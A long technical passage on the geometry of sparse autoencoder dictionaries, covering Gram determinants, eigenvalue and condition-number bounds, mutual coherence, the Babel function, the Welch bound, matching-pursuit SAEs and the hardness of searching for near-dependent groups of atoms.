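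An atom of length 1 is at most 1 away from any span, so adding an atom never raises the determinant. This proves Hadamard's inequality for unit atoms, that the determinant is at most 1 and equals 1 only if all the atoms are orthogonal. For vectors of other lengths, the limit is the product of their squared lengths. Dividing a group's determinant by the determinant left after removing an atom gives that atom's squared residual distance. Removing a_1 from A leaves a determinant of 0.505, so the squared residual distance of a_1 is 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02.

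The determinant is the same for any order of the atoms, but the heights are not, and a near-dependence may not show up in them. Belsley and Klema point to triangular matrices that are nearly singular although none of their diagonal entries is small. For example, let q_1 to q_20 be orthogonal unit vectors, and take 20 atoms with a_1 = q_1 and every later atom a_i = −0.866 q_(i−1) + 0.5 q_i. Every height after the first is 0.5. But a_2 can cancel q_1 and leave 0.58 of q_2, a_3 can cancel that and leave 0.33 of q_3, and so on, so the other 19 atoms together reproduce a_1 to within 0.00003. If a_1 came last, its height would be at most 0.00003. The determinant is about 4 × 10^−12 in either order.

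### How signs separate B from B'

For three atoms with cosines c_12, c_13 and c_23, the determinant is

1 − (c_12² + c_13² + c_23²) + 2 c_12 c_13 c_23.

The signs of the cosines affect only the last term, the product around the triangle, because the cosines are squared elsewhere. Flipping an atom reverses the signs of two of the three cosines and leaves this product unchanged. A negative product reduces the volume and a positive one increases it. The product is negative for every triangle in B and positive for every triangle in B', so the two columns of determinants first differ at the third atom.

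Five atoms contain ten triangles, so the effect is larger. If every pair has the same cosine c, the determinant is

1 − 10c² + 20c³ − 15c⁴ + 4c⁵.

Whether the cosine is 0.24 or −0.24, the constant term 1 and the even-power terms of the determinant add up to 0.374. The odd-power terms add up to 0.280 in absolute value, which raises the determinant of B' to 0.654 and lowers that of B to 0.095.

### What the determinant implies about the smallest eigenvalue

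The eigenvalues of a group of unit atoms add up to n, so all of them except λ_n add up to n − λ_n. Numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. For independent atoms, this gives

det G_S ≤ λ_n × ((n − λ_n)/(n − 1))^(n−1) < λ_n × (n/(n − 1))^(n−1) < e λ_n.

The last step holds because (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1) rises towards e, about 2.718, as n grows. A determinant above 0.28 therefore guarantees a smallest eigenvalue above 0.1 for a group of any size.

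*Two new lower bounds for the smallest singular value* (Shun Xu, 2021) attributes the general form of this bound to Yu and Gu. That form applies to square matrices, so here we use it on R, which has the same singular values as D_S. Lin and Xie later kept the λ_n inside the bracket and solved for it. Their version gives exactly 0.04 for B, where the other four eigenvalues are equal. It gives 0.0045 for A, close to the true 0.005, but only 0.36 for B', where the true value is 0.76.

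The determinant also limits the condition number. *Bounds for the Matrix Condition Number* (2021) presents a result by Merikoski and colleagues from 1997, which for unit atoms becomes

λ_1/λ_n ≤ (1 + √(1 − det G_S))² / det G_S < 4 / det G_S.

The first bound gives 398 for A, which is the exact condition number, 40 for B (the true value is 31) and 3.9 for B' (the true value is 2.6). It is the best bound possible from the determinant, the sum of the eigenvalues and the size of the matrix alone, but it can still be far above the true value. The same article tests a related bound on three random 25 × 25 matrices that all have a condition number of 10. The bound is 12 for the matrix with one small singular value, but about 99 million for the matrix with one large singular value.

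This is also why a small determinant does not prove near-dependence. Take 50 pairs of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 within each pair, and let the pairs be orthogonal to each other. Each pair has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5 and determinant 0.75, so the determinant of the whole group of 100 atoms is 0.75^50, or about 6 in 10 million. Yet the group's smallest eigenvalue is still 0.5, so no combination with squared weights adding up to 1 is shorter than √0.5, or about 0.71, and every variance inflation factor is only 1.33.

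If all 100 atoms had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the determinant would drop to about 8 × 10^−29, with the smallest eigenvalue still at 0.5. This is the extreme case. For a given smallest eigenvalue, the determinant is lowest when all the eigenvalues but one equal it, so

det G_S ≥ λ_n^(n−1) × (n − (n − 1)λ_n).

This inequality is useful for small groups. Three atoms with a determinant of 0.01 must have a smallest eigenvalue of at most 0.059. They reach that limit when all three are near-duplicates with pairwise cosines of 0.94. For five atoms with the determinant of B, the limit is 0.41. A small determinant is therefore good evidence of near-dependence for two or three atoms, weak evidence for five, and almost none for 100.

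### Comparing groups of different sizes

The determinant shrinks with almost every atom added, so raw determinants are comparable only between groups of equal size. A simple correction is the log-determinant per atom, (ln det G_S)/n, which is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues. It is −1.54 for A, −0.47 for B, −0.085 for B' and −0.14 for the group of 50 pairs. The last value is now close to zero, as it should be for a group that is far from dependent.

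But an average can obscure a single near-dependence. Adding 97 atoms to A that are orthogonal to it and to each other leaves the determinant at 0.01 and the smallest eigenvalue at 0.005, but raises the log-determinant per atom from −1.54 to −0.046. By this measure, the enlarged group would look closer to orthogonal than B'. The average describes the group as a whole, so it cannot replace the smallest eigenvalue or the inflation factors.

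A second correction compares the determinant with its value for random directions. The squared distance of a random atom from the span of i others averages 1 − i/d. The distribution of this distance is the same whichever i atoms came before, as *Random homomorphisms into the orthogonality graph* (2021) uses in computing such averages, so the heights are independent and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

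expected det G_S = (1 − 0/d)(1 − 1/d)(1 − 2/d) … (1 − (n − 1)/d).

In 768 dimensions, this gives the following values, shown next to the approximate smallest eigenvalue of a random group:

| Atoms | Expected determinant | Log of it, per atom | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.987 | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.94 | −0.006 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.78 | −0.012 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.36 | −0.026 | 0.60 |
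| 80 | 0.014 | −0.053 | 0.46 |

Even the value per atom falls as the group grows, by roughly (n − 1)/(2d), so it is best to subtract the baseline here too. The table also shows that the previous bound can be loose. For 80 random atoms, dividing the determinant by e guarantees only that the smallest eigenvalue is at least 0.005, while the actual value is about 0.46.

Random determinants vary little around these averages. *Limit theorems for random simplices in high dimensions* (2017) expresses the volumes of random parallelotopes using products of independent variables from the Beta family. For unit vectors, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.6% for five atoms and 11% for 80. The determinants of B and B' are both far below the baseline of 0.987, so comparing them with it correctly identifies both groups as related, but does not show that only B is close to dependent.

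As with the smallest eigenvalue, random groups from the same dictionary are a safer baseline. For 80 random directions within a 200-dimensional subspace, the expected determinant would be about 10^−8 instead of 0.014.

Large groups also need logarithms because their determinants can be too small to store. For 768 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected determinant is about 10^−332, smaller than any positive number in the standard 64-bit format. In *Spectral Certificates and Projection-DPP Rounding for Determinantal MAP Selection*, Richard Xu (2026) recommends adding up the logarithms of the Cholesky diagonal and doubling the sum, which avoids computing the determinant itself. If the factorization fails because of rounding, a common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal. Xu warns that this changes the problem and that people should declare it. The change can be large for near-dependent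 groups. In A, adding 0.01 to the diagonal raises the determinant from 0.01 to 0.03.

Low-precision storage can have a similar effect. *Small singular values can increase in lower precision* (2023) confirms in numerical experiments that reducing a matrix's precision can increase its small singular values. A group that was exactly dependent before rounding may therefore have a small positive determinant afterwards.

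### The Farrar-Glauber test and its critics

Farrar and Glauber (1964), in *Multicollinearity in regression analysis*, a working paper that they published in a journal in 1967, based a test for collinearity on the determinant of the correlation matrix R of the explanatory variables. This matrix is the Gram matrix of the variables after centring and scaling to length 1. For N observations and p variables, Weisstein, in *Farrar-Glauber Test*, gives the statistic as

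χ² = −[N − 1 − (2p + 5)/6] × ln det R.

If the variables are uncorrelated, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p(p − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. Farrar and Glauber added tests for individual variables, based on the inverse of R, and tests for the correlation of each pair after accounting for the other variables.

Applying this test to atoms is nearly the same as comparing a group with random directions. The 768 coordinates are the observations and the five atoms are the variables, ignoring the small effect of centring. The chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has a mean of 10, which corresponds to a determinant of 0.987, as in the table above. The test rejects at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 18.3. The statistic is about 1,800 for B and 325 for the harmless B'. The test would reject even five atoms with cosines of 0.06, which give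 a statistic of 25, although their smallest eigenvalue is 0.94.

Belsley and Klema likewise complained that, in regression, the test often detects non-orthogonality when all the coefficients are estimated well. They also objected that it treats the explanatory variables as a random sample, whereas the classical regression model treats them as fixed. Finally, they argued that collinearity concerns whether the data can identify the coefficients at all, which comes before any statistical estimation. The objection about random sampling also applies to a trained dictionary, whose atoms are fixed by training, so a significance level has no clear meaning for them.

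Yoel Haitovsky proposed reversing the test, so that the null hypothesis is a singular correlation matrix. Rockwell (1975) supported this after examining published correlation matrices in sociology, and regarded the determinant as a measure of how severe collinearity is. Belsley and Klema thought Haitovsky's version had the same faults as the original. Reversing the hypotheses does at least make it a test for near-dependence instead of for any departure from orthogonality.

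They also rejected the determinant itself, because multiplying the n × n identity matrix by a small number α gives a determinant of α^n, which can be arbitrarily small even though the columns stay orthogonal. Scaling every atom to length 1 removes this problem, but the group of 50 pairs shows that many moderate eigenvalues below 1 can still multiply to nearly zero.

### Using determinants to choose varied sets

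A determinantal point process chooses a random subset, with the probability of each subset S proportional to the determinant of the similarity matrix restricted to S. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal point processes for machine learning*, describe these processes as models of repulsion that arise in quantum physics and random matrix theory. If the similarities are cosines, this determinant is the squared volume spanned by the unit vectors in S, so the process favours sets that are closer to orthogonal, as *DiverseFlow* (2025) explains. Dividing each determinant by det(G + I), where G is the Gram matrix of all the items and I is the identity, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

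For the three atoms of A, this divisor is 6.02. The process picks only a_1 and a_2 with probability 1/6.02, or 17%, and all three atoms with probability 0.01/6.02, or 0.17%. If the three atoms were orthogonal, each of the eight subsets would have a probability of 12.5%. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) notes that fixing the size of the subset gives the same distribution as volume-squared sampling, a method for choosing representative columns of a matrix. With the size fixed at two, it selects the orthogonal pair from A about half the time and each of the other two pairs about a quarter of the time.

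Finding the set of a given size with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves it in every case. Richard Xu studies how to certify that a set is close to the best. By interlacing, the determinant of any set of n items is at most the product of the n largest eigenvalues of the full matrix. The certificate is the gap between the logarithm of this bound and the log-determinant of the chosen set. If the gap is 0.1, the set's determinant is at least 90% of the largest possible.

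Xu's main result says when to expect a small gap. Let U be the matrix of the n leading eigenvectors, with one row per item, and U_S the rows for the chosen items. Then

det(L_S) ≥ (product of the n largest eigenvalues) × det(U_S)²,

where L_S is the chosen set's part of the similarity matrix. The factors det(U_S)² add up to 1 over all sets of size n, so they form a probability distribution, and a set drawn from it has an expected gap no larger than the distribution's entropy. In Xu's smallest example, the matrix has non-zero eigenvalues 9 and 4 and the task is to choose two of three items. The ceiling is 36, but each pair has probability 1/3 and a determinant of 12. In a controlled experiment with 25 items and sets of five, Xu kept the eigenvalues fixed and only spread the leading eigenvectors over more items. The gap grew from 0 to 8.05, which means that the best set had only about 1/3,000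 of the ceiling.

For an SAE dictionary, the certificate is less useful. If 4,096 unit atoms fill 768 dimensions evenly, the full Gram matrix has 768 eigenvalues of 5.33 and the rest are zero. The upper bound on the determinant for ten atoms is then 5.33^10, about 19 million, while Hadamard's inequality gives a bound of 1. Near-dependent groups also have the smallest determinants, so ruling them out requires a lower bound. For a group of n atoms, interlacing gives a lower bound equal to the product of the n smallest eigenvalues of the full matrix. In an overcomplete dictionary this product is zero for every group size, so this kind of certificate cannot show that the dictionary contains no near-dependent groups.

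### Determinants compared with pairwise penalties

Some training methods discourage redundancy by penalizing each pair separately. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) starts from a log-determinant, which prevents both dead and redundant components, and replaces it with two simpler penalties. One keeps the variance of every component above zero, and the other sums the squared correlations between pairs. In the paper's experiments, training without either penalty collapsed, the variance penalty prevented dead components, and the pairwise penalty prevented redundancy.

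Those correlations are between the components' outputs rather than decoder directions, but the same mathematics applies to any Gram matrix. When the cosines are small, the log-determinant is approximately minus the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs, and the next term contains the products around triangles. The pairwise penalty keeps only the first term. It would therefore be the same for B and B', although their log-determinants are −2.36 and −0.42.

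Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, compare the two approaches for image generation, where the aim is to get different images from the same prompt. They calculate how strongly each objective pushes on the entries of the similarity matrix. For a group of n items, the push from the log-determinant divided by the push from a plain sum of pairwise similarities is

(2/√(n(n − 1))) × √(1/λ_1² + … + 1/λ_n²),

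leaving out a small constant that they add for numerical stability. The formula holds for any positive definite Gram matrix and gives 163 for A, 11 for B and 1.2 for B'. The log-determinant thus pushes hardest where a group is closest to dependence. In their application all similarities are positive. With atoms, whose cosines can be negative, a penalty on the plain sum would do harm: it would push the cosines in B from −0.24 towards −0.25, where the five atoms become exactly dependent.

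The measured benefit is much smaller than these ratios suggest. With batches of five images and everything else the same, the log-determinant reached a Vendi score (roughly the effective number of different images, at most 5) of 4.802, compared with 4.801 for the pairwise sum and 4.735 without either. When Lee and colleagues used the images to train classifiers with one real example per class, accuracy on both datasets was half a percentage point higher with the log-determinant than with the pairwise sum, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The log-determinant's advantage over an older contrastive method widened as batches grew from 3 to 16 images, as expected if larger sets contain more relations that pairwise comparisons miss. But that method also differed in its similarity measure and in how it preserved image quality, so the determinant may account for only part of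 the advantage.

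## Mutual coherence and the Babel function

Mutual coherence and the Babel function summarize the Gram matrix of the whole dictionary, whereas eigenvalues and determinants describe one group at a time. Each gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of every group of a given size, with no need to list the groups. The bounds always hold, but in a dictionary as large as an SAE's they are useful only for small groups.

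### Adding up the cosines in a row

Mutual coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms. In *Greed is Good* (2004), Tropp calls it a "blunt instrument" because it reflects only the most extreme pair and can mislead when most other cosines are tiny. Tropp therefore introduced cumulative coherence, now usually called the Babel function. Babel(r) is the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and r others.

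The definition seems to require a search through all sets of r atoms. But for any one atom, the total is largest when the r others are those with the largest absolute cosines to it, so sorting is enough:

1. Take the absolute values of the Gram matrix and ignore the diagonal.
2. Sort each row from largest to smallest.
3. Add up the first r entries of each row.
4. Take the largest of these totals.

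In example A, where a_3 is nearly a mixture of the orthogonal atoms a_1 and a_2, the sorted rows are (0.7036, 0), (0.7036, 0) and (0.7036, 0.7036). The largest first entry is 0.7036, which is both Babel(1) and the mutual coherence. The rows sum to 0.70, 0.70 and 1.41, so Babel(2) is 1.41. In B and B' every absolute cosine is 0.24, so Babel(r) is 0.24r in both, up to Babel(4) = 0.96.

A dictionary of 4,096 atoms has 8.4 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds. Larger dictionaries need more time but not much more memory, because the computer can calculate, sort and discard the Gram matrix one row at a time.

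Babel(r) never falls as r grows, and it is at most rμ but can be much smaller. In one of Tropp's examples, each atom is a signal that starts at its own time step and is multiplied by β at each later step. Two atoms that start j steps apart have a cosine of β^j. With β = 0.2, the coherence is 0.2, so rμ grows without limit. Babel(r) stays below 0.5 for every r because each atom overlaps noticeably with only a few neighbours.

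### A bound on every eigenvalue

The link to near-dependence comes from Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix using the sums of its rows. Let λ be an eigenvalue of G_S for a group of n atoms, with eigenvector v, and let v_i be the entry of v with the largest absolute value. Row i of the equation G_S v = λv is

v_i + (the sum of G_ij v_j over all j ≠ i) = λv_i,

because the diagonal entry is 1. Moving v_i to the right and dividing by it gives

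λ − 1 = the sum of G_ij (v_j / v_i) over all j ≠ i.

No ratio v_j/v_i exceeds 1 in absolute value, so |λ − 1| is at most the sum of the absolute cosines between atom i and the other n − 1 atoms. That sum is at most Babel(n − 1). Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, a textbook, states the result for both ends of the spectrum:

1 − Babel(n − 1) ≤ λ_n ≤ λ_1 ≤ 1 + Babel(n − 1).

| | A | B | B' |
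|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual coherence | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Babel(n − 1) | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Guaranteed smallest eigenvalue | none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Actual smallest eigenvalue | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The guarantee is exact for B and far too low for B'. Both groups have the same absolute cosines, so any lower bound that uses only absolute values must be low enough to hold for B. In B, all the cosines are negative and the weights in the shortest combination are equal, so every inequality in the derivation holds with equality. In B', the upper limit is exact, since the largest eigenvalue is 1.96.

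If Babel(n − 1) is below 1, every group of n atoms in the dictionary is independent. Each atom's squared residual distance is at least the smallest eigenvalue of the group's Gram matrix, which is at least 1 − Babel(n − 1), so no variance inflation factor in the group can exceed 1/(1 − Babel(n − 1)). For B this limit is 25, and the actual value is 5.6.

A Babel value above 1 doesn't establish whether a group is nearly dependent, because the lower limit it gives for the smallest eigenvalue is negative, and eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are never negative anyway. A has a Babel value of 1.41 and is very nearly dependent. Five atoms with every cosine at +0.3 have a Babel value of 1.2, but their smallest eigenvalue is 0.7. For 100 atoms with every cosine at 0.5, the Babel value is 49.5 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5.

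The same inequality also gives a necessary condition. If a group's smallest eigenvalue is λ_n, at least one member must have absolute cosines to the others that add up to 1 − λ_n or more. The derivation shows that the atom with the largest weight in the shortest combination is such a member. In A that is a_3, whose absolute cosines add up to 1.41. If every member's total is well below 1, we can therefore rule out near-dependence without computing any eigenvalues.

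For an already chosen group of n features, it is better to use the row sums of the group's own Gram matrix than the dictionary's Babel(n − 1), which comes from the worst row in the whole dictionary's Gram matrix.

### Why a high total is weak evidence

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, explain Babel(r) as a measure of how well r atoms can approximate another atom. This intuition is helpful but loose. Babel(4) is 0.96 in both B and B', but the other four atoms reproduce 82% of each atom's squared length in B and 13% in B'.

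The Babel function also becomes less informative as r grows, because small chance overlaps add up. The equal mixture of nine orthogonal atoms in the earlier example has cosines with those atoms that add up to 2.98. For a typical atom among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nine largest absolute cosines add up to about 1.1, so the mixture stands out. An equal mixture of 99 orthogonal atoms has a cosine of only 0.10 with each of them. Its 99 largest absolute cosines add up to roughly 10, compared with about 9 for a typical random atom. This mixture is as close to dependent as the first, but its Babel total is hard to distinguish from chance.

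### How large a group coherence can certify

Since Babel(n − 1) is at most (n − 1)μ, a group of n atoms must be independent if (n − 1)μ < 1, or equivalently if

n < 1 + 1/μ.

The number of atoms in the smallest dependent set is called the spark of the dictionary, and by this inequality it is at least 1 + 1/μ. Computing the spark would require a search through combinations of atoms, as Lu points out, whereas computing μ only requires comparing pairs.

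The Babel function can guarantee independence for much larger groups than coherence can when overlaps are concentrated in a few neighbours. For Tropp's decaying signals with β = 0.2, coherence guarantees independence only up to five atoms, while the Babel function guarantees it for any finite number, with a smallest Gram matrix eigenvalue above 0.5. The actual smallest eigenvalue never falls below about 0.67.

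An SAE dictionary has no such favourable structure, and its size alone limits what coherence can certify. The limit is the Welch bound. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* traces it to a 1974 paper by Welch and, in the form used here, to work by Strohmer and Heath in 2003. It follows from counting eigenvalues:

- The Gram matrix of all m atoms has eigenvalues that add up to m, and at most d of them are non-zero.
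- The sum of their squares is smallest when those d eigenvalues are equal, so it is at least m²/d.
- The sum of squared eigenvalues equals the sum of squared entries of the matrix. The diagonal contributes m, so the squared cosines off the diagonal add up to at least m²/d − m.
- There are m(m − 1) entries off the diagonal, so the average squared cosine is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

The largest squared cosine cannot be smaller than the average, and therefore

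μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

Equality holds only when all pairs of atoms have the same absolute cosine and the atoms fill the space evenly, an arrangement called an equiangular tight frame.

With m = 4,096 and d = 768, the Welch bound is 0.0325. Even in a dictionary that reached it, coherence would guarantee linear independence only for groups of up to 31 atoms, since 30 × 0.0325 is 0.98 and 31 × 0.0325 is 1.01. The Babel function cannot extend the guarantee to larger groups at this size. Lu proves that Babel(r) is at least r times the Welch bound for every r below √(m − 1), here up to 63, so Babel(31) is above 1 in every dictionary with these dimensions.

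Codes with 40 active atoms are unique if every group of 80 atoms is linearly independent, and coherence guarantees this only when it is below 1/79, or 0.0127. With 4,096 atoms, coherence that low is impossible in fewer than 2,474 dimensions. Adding atoms raises the lower bound on coherence, which approaches 1/√d. In a very overcomplete dictionary, coherence can therefore guarantee independence only for groups of up to about √d atoms, and doubling that group size takes four times as many dimensions.

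Real dictionaries don't reach the Welch bound. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes an attempt to spread 32,000 directions as evenly as possible in 768 dimensions, as a baseline for the geometry of a learned dictionary. After six hours of optimization on an A100 GPU, the coherence was 0.0659, compared with a bound of 0.0356. Random directions have much higher coherence, because the largest of 8.4 million cosines is far above the average.

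| Dictionary in 768 dimensions | Coherence | Largest group that coherence certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 atoms at the Welch bound | 0.0325 | 31 |
| 32,000 atoms, numerically optimized | 0.0659 | 16 |
| 4,096 random atoms | about 0.19 | 6 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at cosine 0.97 | at least 0.97 | at most 2 |

For random atoms, the Babel function raises the limit to nine at most, because a typical atom's nine largest absolute cosines add up to more than 1. Yet Lu notes that any 768 random directions are independent with probability one. The smallest eigenvalue for a typical group of 80 is 0.46, so the low limit is a weakness of the test, not the dictionary. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that when features are read back with a linear decoder, the Welch bound limits what coherence can guarantee, but better decoders may still exist.

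The last row of the table is the most relevant to trained SAEs. If one near-duplicate pair has a cosine of 0.97, coherence guarantees linear independence only for pairs of atoms. The Babel function doesn't help, because any third atom with an absolute cosine of 0.03 or more to either member raises Babel(2) to at least 1, and in 768 dimensions many atoms meet that condition by chance. Removing one member of the pair would restore the guarantee for the rest of the dictionary, so it is worth checking whether a high coherence comes from a few atoms or from thousands.

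### The maximum and the rest of the distribution

A near-opposite pair raises coherence as much as a near-duplicate pair. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) records the cosine of largest magnitude between each atom and any other. The decoder cosine of a near-opposite pair is close to −1, so the coherence of the whole dictionary is close to 1. But if an SAE has only positive coefficients, there is little benefit to using both atoms of such a pair on the same input.

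A histogram of each atom's nearest-neighbour cosine is more informative than the maximum alone. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) plots these cosines for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, to check whether SAEs use large numbers of atoms on a single curved feature, which would make neighbouring atoms almost coincide. The cosines were higher than for random directions, but few were extreme. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a nearest-neighbour cosine above 0.97. That is less than 1% of the atoms even in Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries, which have about 16,000, but it is enough to make coherence useless as a guarantee. SAEs for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had more high cosines.

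Averages have the opposite weakness, because a few near-dependent groups barely change them. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the mean squared cosine over all pairs, which the Welch argument bounds directly. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the squared cosines of all pairs add up to at least 8,900. A near-duplicate pair adds 0.94 to that total, or about 0.01%.

The average absolute cosine between atoms can reveal a problem that affects the whole dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and varied the number of atoms that could be active at once. The average was lowest when this number matched the true number of active features. When it was too high or too low, atoms mixed several correlated features together and the average rose. The average can therefore help in choosing an SAE's sparsity, but finding near-dependent groups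 requires information about individual atoms.

Some measures fall between the maximum and the mean by summing an atom's cosines with its closest neighbours. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) defines crowding as the mean cosine between an atom and its ten nearest neighbours. Ten times this value is nearly the atom's own contribution to Babel(10), except that crowding uses signed cosines and so ignores near-opposites. The paper's main SAEs were TopK models with 8,192 atoms in 512 dimensions, trained on Pythia-70M. The same number of random directions in 512 dimensions would have a crowding of about 0.15, so the ten cosines would sum to about 1.5 and the Babel guarantee would fail well before groups reached eleven atoms.

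Lim and colleagues used crowding to predict which atoms are stable, meaning that they reappear when training starts from a different random initialization. Crowded atoms were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in where to place each atom. With k = 64, crowding alone gave an AUROC of 0.816, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable atom ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. Firing frequency gave 0.610.

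Crowded atoms might be easier to match with atoms in the other dictionary that represent different features, so they also compared when the matched atoms fired. The median correlation was 0.90, and it was higher for the most crowded tenth of atoms (0.95) than for the most isolated tenth (0.87). Near-duplicates were rare at every sparsity level they tried. In these SAEs, then, moderate overlap with many neighbours is not a sign that an atom is an accident of training. Whether that overlap makes the atom's coefficient harder to determine depends on which neighbours are active at the same time.

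### Coherent dictionaries with separated codes

A dictionary can contain many overlapping atoms and still produce codes in which the active atoms overlap little. Two studies from 2025 measured the Babel function separately for full dictionaries and for atoms selected together. Both examine the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which replaces the usual encoder with an older algorithm that selects one atom at a time:

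1. Start with the activation minus the fixed offset, and call this the residual.
2. Find the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, and use that inner product as its coefficient.
3. Subtract the atom times its coefficient from the residual.
4. Repeat until the code has the desired number of atoms.

After each subtraction the residual is orthogonal to the atom just chosen, so a near-duplicate of that atom is unlikely to be chosen next. If the near-duplicate has cosine 0.97 with the chosen atom, only the part of it orthogonal to that atom contributes to its score, and that part has length 0.24. A standard encoder computes all coefficients at once, so selecting one feature does not lower the scores of its near-duplicates.

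Costa and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,000 atoms on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using ten atoms per image. They compared MP-SAE with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which differ in how they set small coefficients to zero. MP-SAE had higher Babel values than the other four for the full dictionary, but lower values for the atoms it selected together. The four standard SAEs ranked similarly on both measures, with ReLU highest and TopK lowest.

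The learned atoms suggest where the overlap comes from. The MP-SAE atoms with the largest average coefficients resemble whole digits, while the most frequently used resemble pen strokes. The algorithm tends to select a digit atom first and then refine it with strokes. A digit atom overlaps with the strokes that make up the digit, but after it is subtracted, the strokes selected next mostly describe what it left out.

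*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same researchers, repeats the measurement on four image models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). The SAEs had 25 times as many atoms as dimensions and were trained on final-layer activations for ImageNet. The full MP-SAE dictionaries again had higher Babel values, while the atoms selected together had lower ones. The same result held in a small four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, where each code had about 100 active atoms.

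Costa and colleagues reverse this direction in one sentence of their appendix, where they describe the full dictionaries as having low Babel values and the selected atoms as having higher ones. This must be a slip, because in the same sentence they call the full dictionaries coherent, which means high Babel values by the definition just above it. The figure caption, the main text and the second paper also all give the direction stated here.

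For the image models, the high Babel values in the full dictionaries probably reflect widespread overlap between features. A few near-duplicates could also produce high values, because the Babel function is a maximum, but the second paper's histograms show that cosines spread much more widely in the MP-SAE dictionaries than in the standard ones, where they cluster sharply around zero.

For the selected atoms, TopK is the fairest comparison with MP-SAE because ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK don't fix the number of active atoms on each input, and a larger active set has more chances of a high total. MP-SAE still has lower values than TopK. However, the experiments on image models used one SAE for each combination of model and sparsity, so they don't show how much the values vary between training runs.

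Higher coherence can also be correct. *From Flat to Hierarchical* used artificial data built from 20 known directions, arranged as parents and children, with chosen cosines between related directions. With cosines of 0 or 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the true directions, including their overlaps. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed parents into their children, which created overlaps that the true dictionary lacked, even when all the true directions were orthogonal. At 0.9 every method did worse, and MP-SAE tended to use a single child for each parent. A low Babel value would therefore be the wrong target for a dictionary whose true features overlap.

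Low Babel values among the selected atoms don't guarantee that the algorithm selected the right ones, either. Suppose an activation is a_1 + a_2 in example A. Its inner products are 1 with a_1, 1 with a_2 and 1.41 with a_3, so matching pursuit picks a_3. Subtracting the a_3 component leaves only 1% of the squared length, and the remainder's inner products with a_1 and a_2 are 0.01. The code then consists almost entirely of a_3, with no overlap among its important atoms, although the activation was built from a_1 and a_2. Selecting one atom at a time avoids using near-dependent atoms together by choosing one of the possible codes, which can be the wrong one.

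## Searching a large dictionary for near-dependent groups

Coherence and the Babel function cannot rule out near-dependent groups in a trained dictionary, so finding any such groups requires a search. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms contains 8.4 million pairs, 11 billion triples and about 10^16 groups of five. If a graphics card can test a billion small groups per second, testing all the triples takes 11 seconds, but the groups of five take 111 days and the groups of six about 200 years. With 49,152 atoms, the triples take five and a half hours and the groups of five 76,000 years. Exhaustive search is therefore practical for triples, but larger groups need shortcuts that can miss some of them.

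### What the hardness results rule out

No known method avoids this growth in every case. In *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a matrix has a dependent set of at most k columns. The problem remains NP-complete if the set must have exactly k columns and contain a given one, which means deciding whether k − 1 other atoms reproduce a particular atom exactly. They prove the main result by turning a graph into a matrix with one column per edge. The matrix has a dependent set of q(q − 1)/2 columns exactly when the graph has q vertices that are all joined to each other, and finding such vertices is known to be hard.

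They also show that it is NP-hard to certify the restricted isometry property (RIP), which requires every group of up to k atoms to have all its Gram eigenvalues between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. *Exponential Inapproximability of Selecting a Maximum Volume Sub-matrix* (Civril and Magdon-Ismail, 2010) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always get within a certain exponentially small factor of the largest volume. Near-dependent groups have small volumes, and the smallest volume is even harder to approximate. It is zero exactly when some group of k atoms is dependent, so a method that came within any fixed factor of it would also determine whether a dependent group exists, which is the problem Tillmann and Pfetsch studied.

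These results apply to practical searches only in a limited way, for three reasons. First, the group size k is part of the input, so the results don't cover triples, where the work grows only as m³. Second, they concern the worst case, and the matrices in the proof are very different from a trained dictionary. Even the smallest one contains a number with 350 digits. Third, the RIP proof uses a δ so close to 1 that certifying the property amounts to ruling out exact dependence, so the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find, for example, eigenvalues below 0.01.

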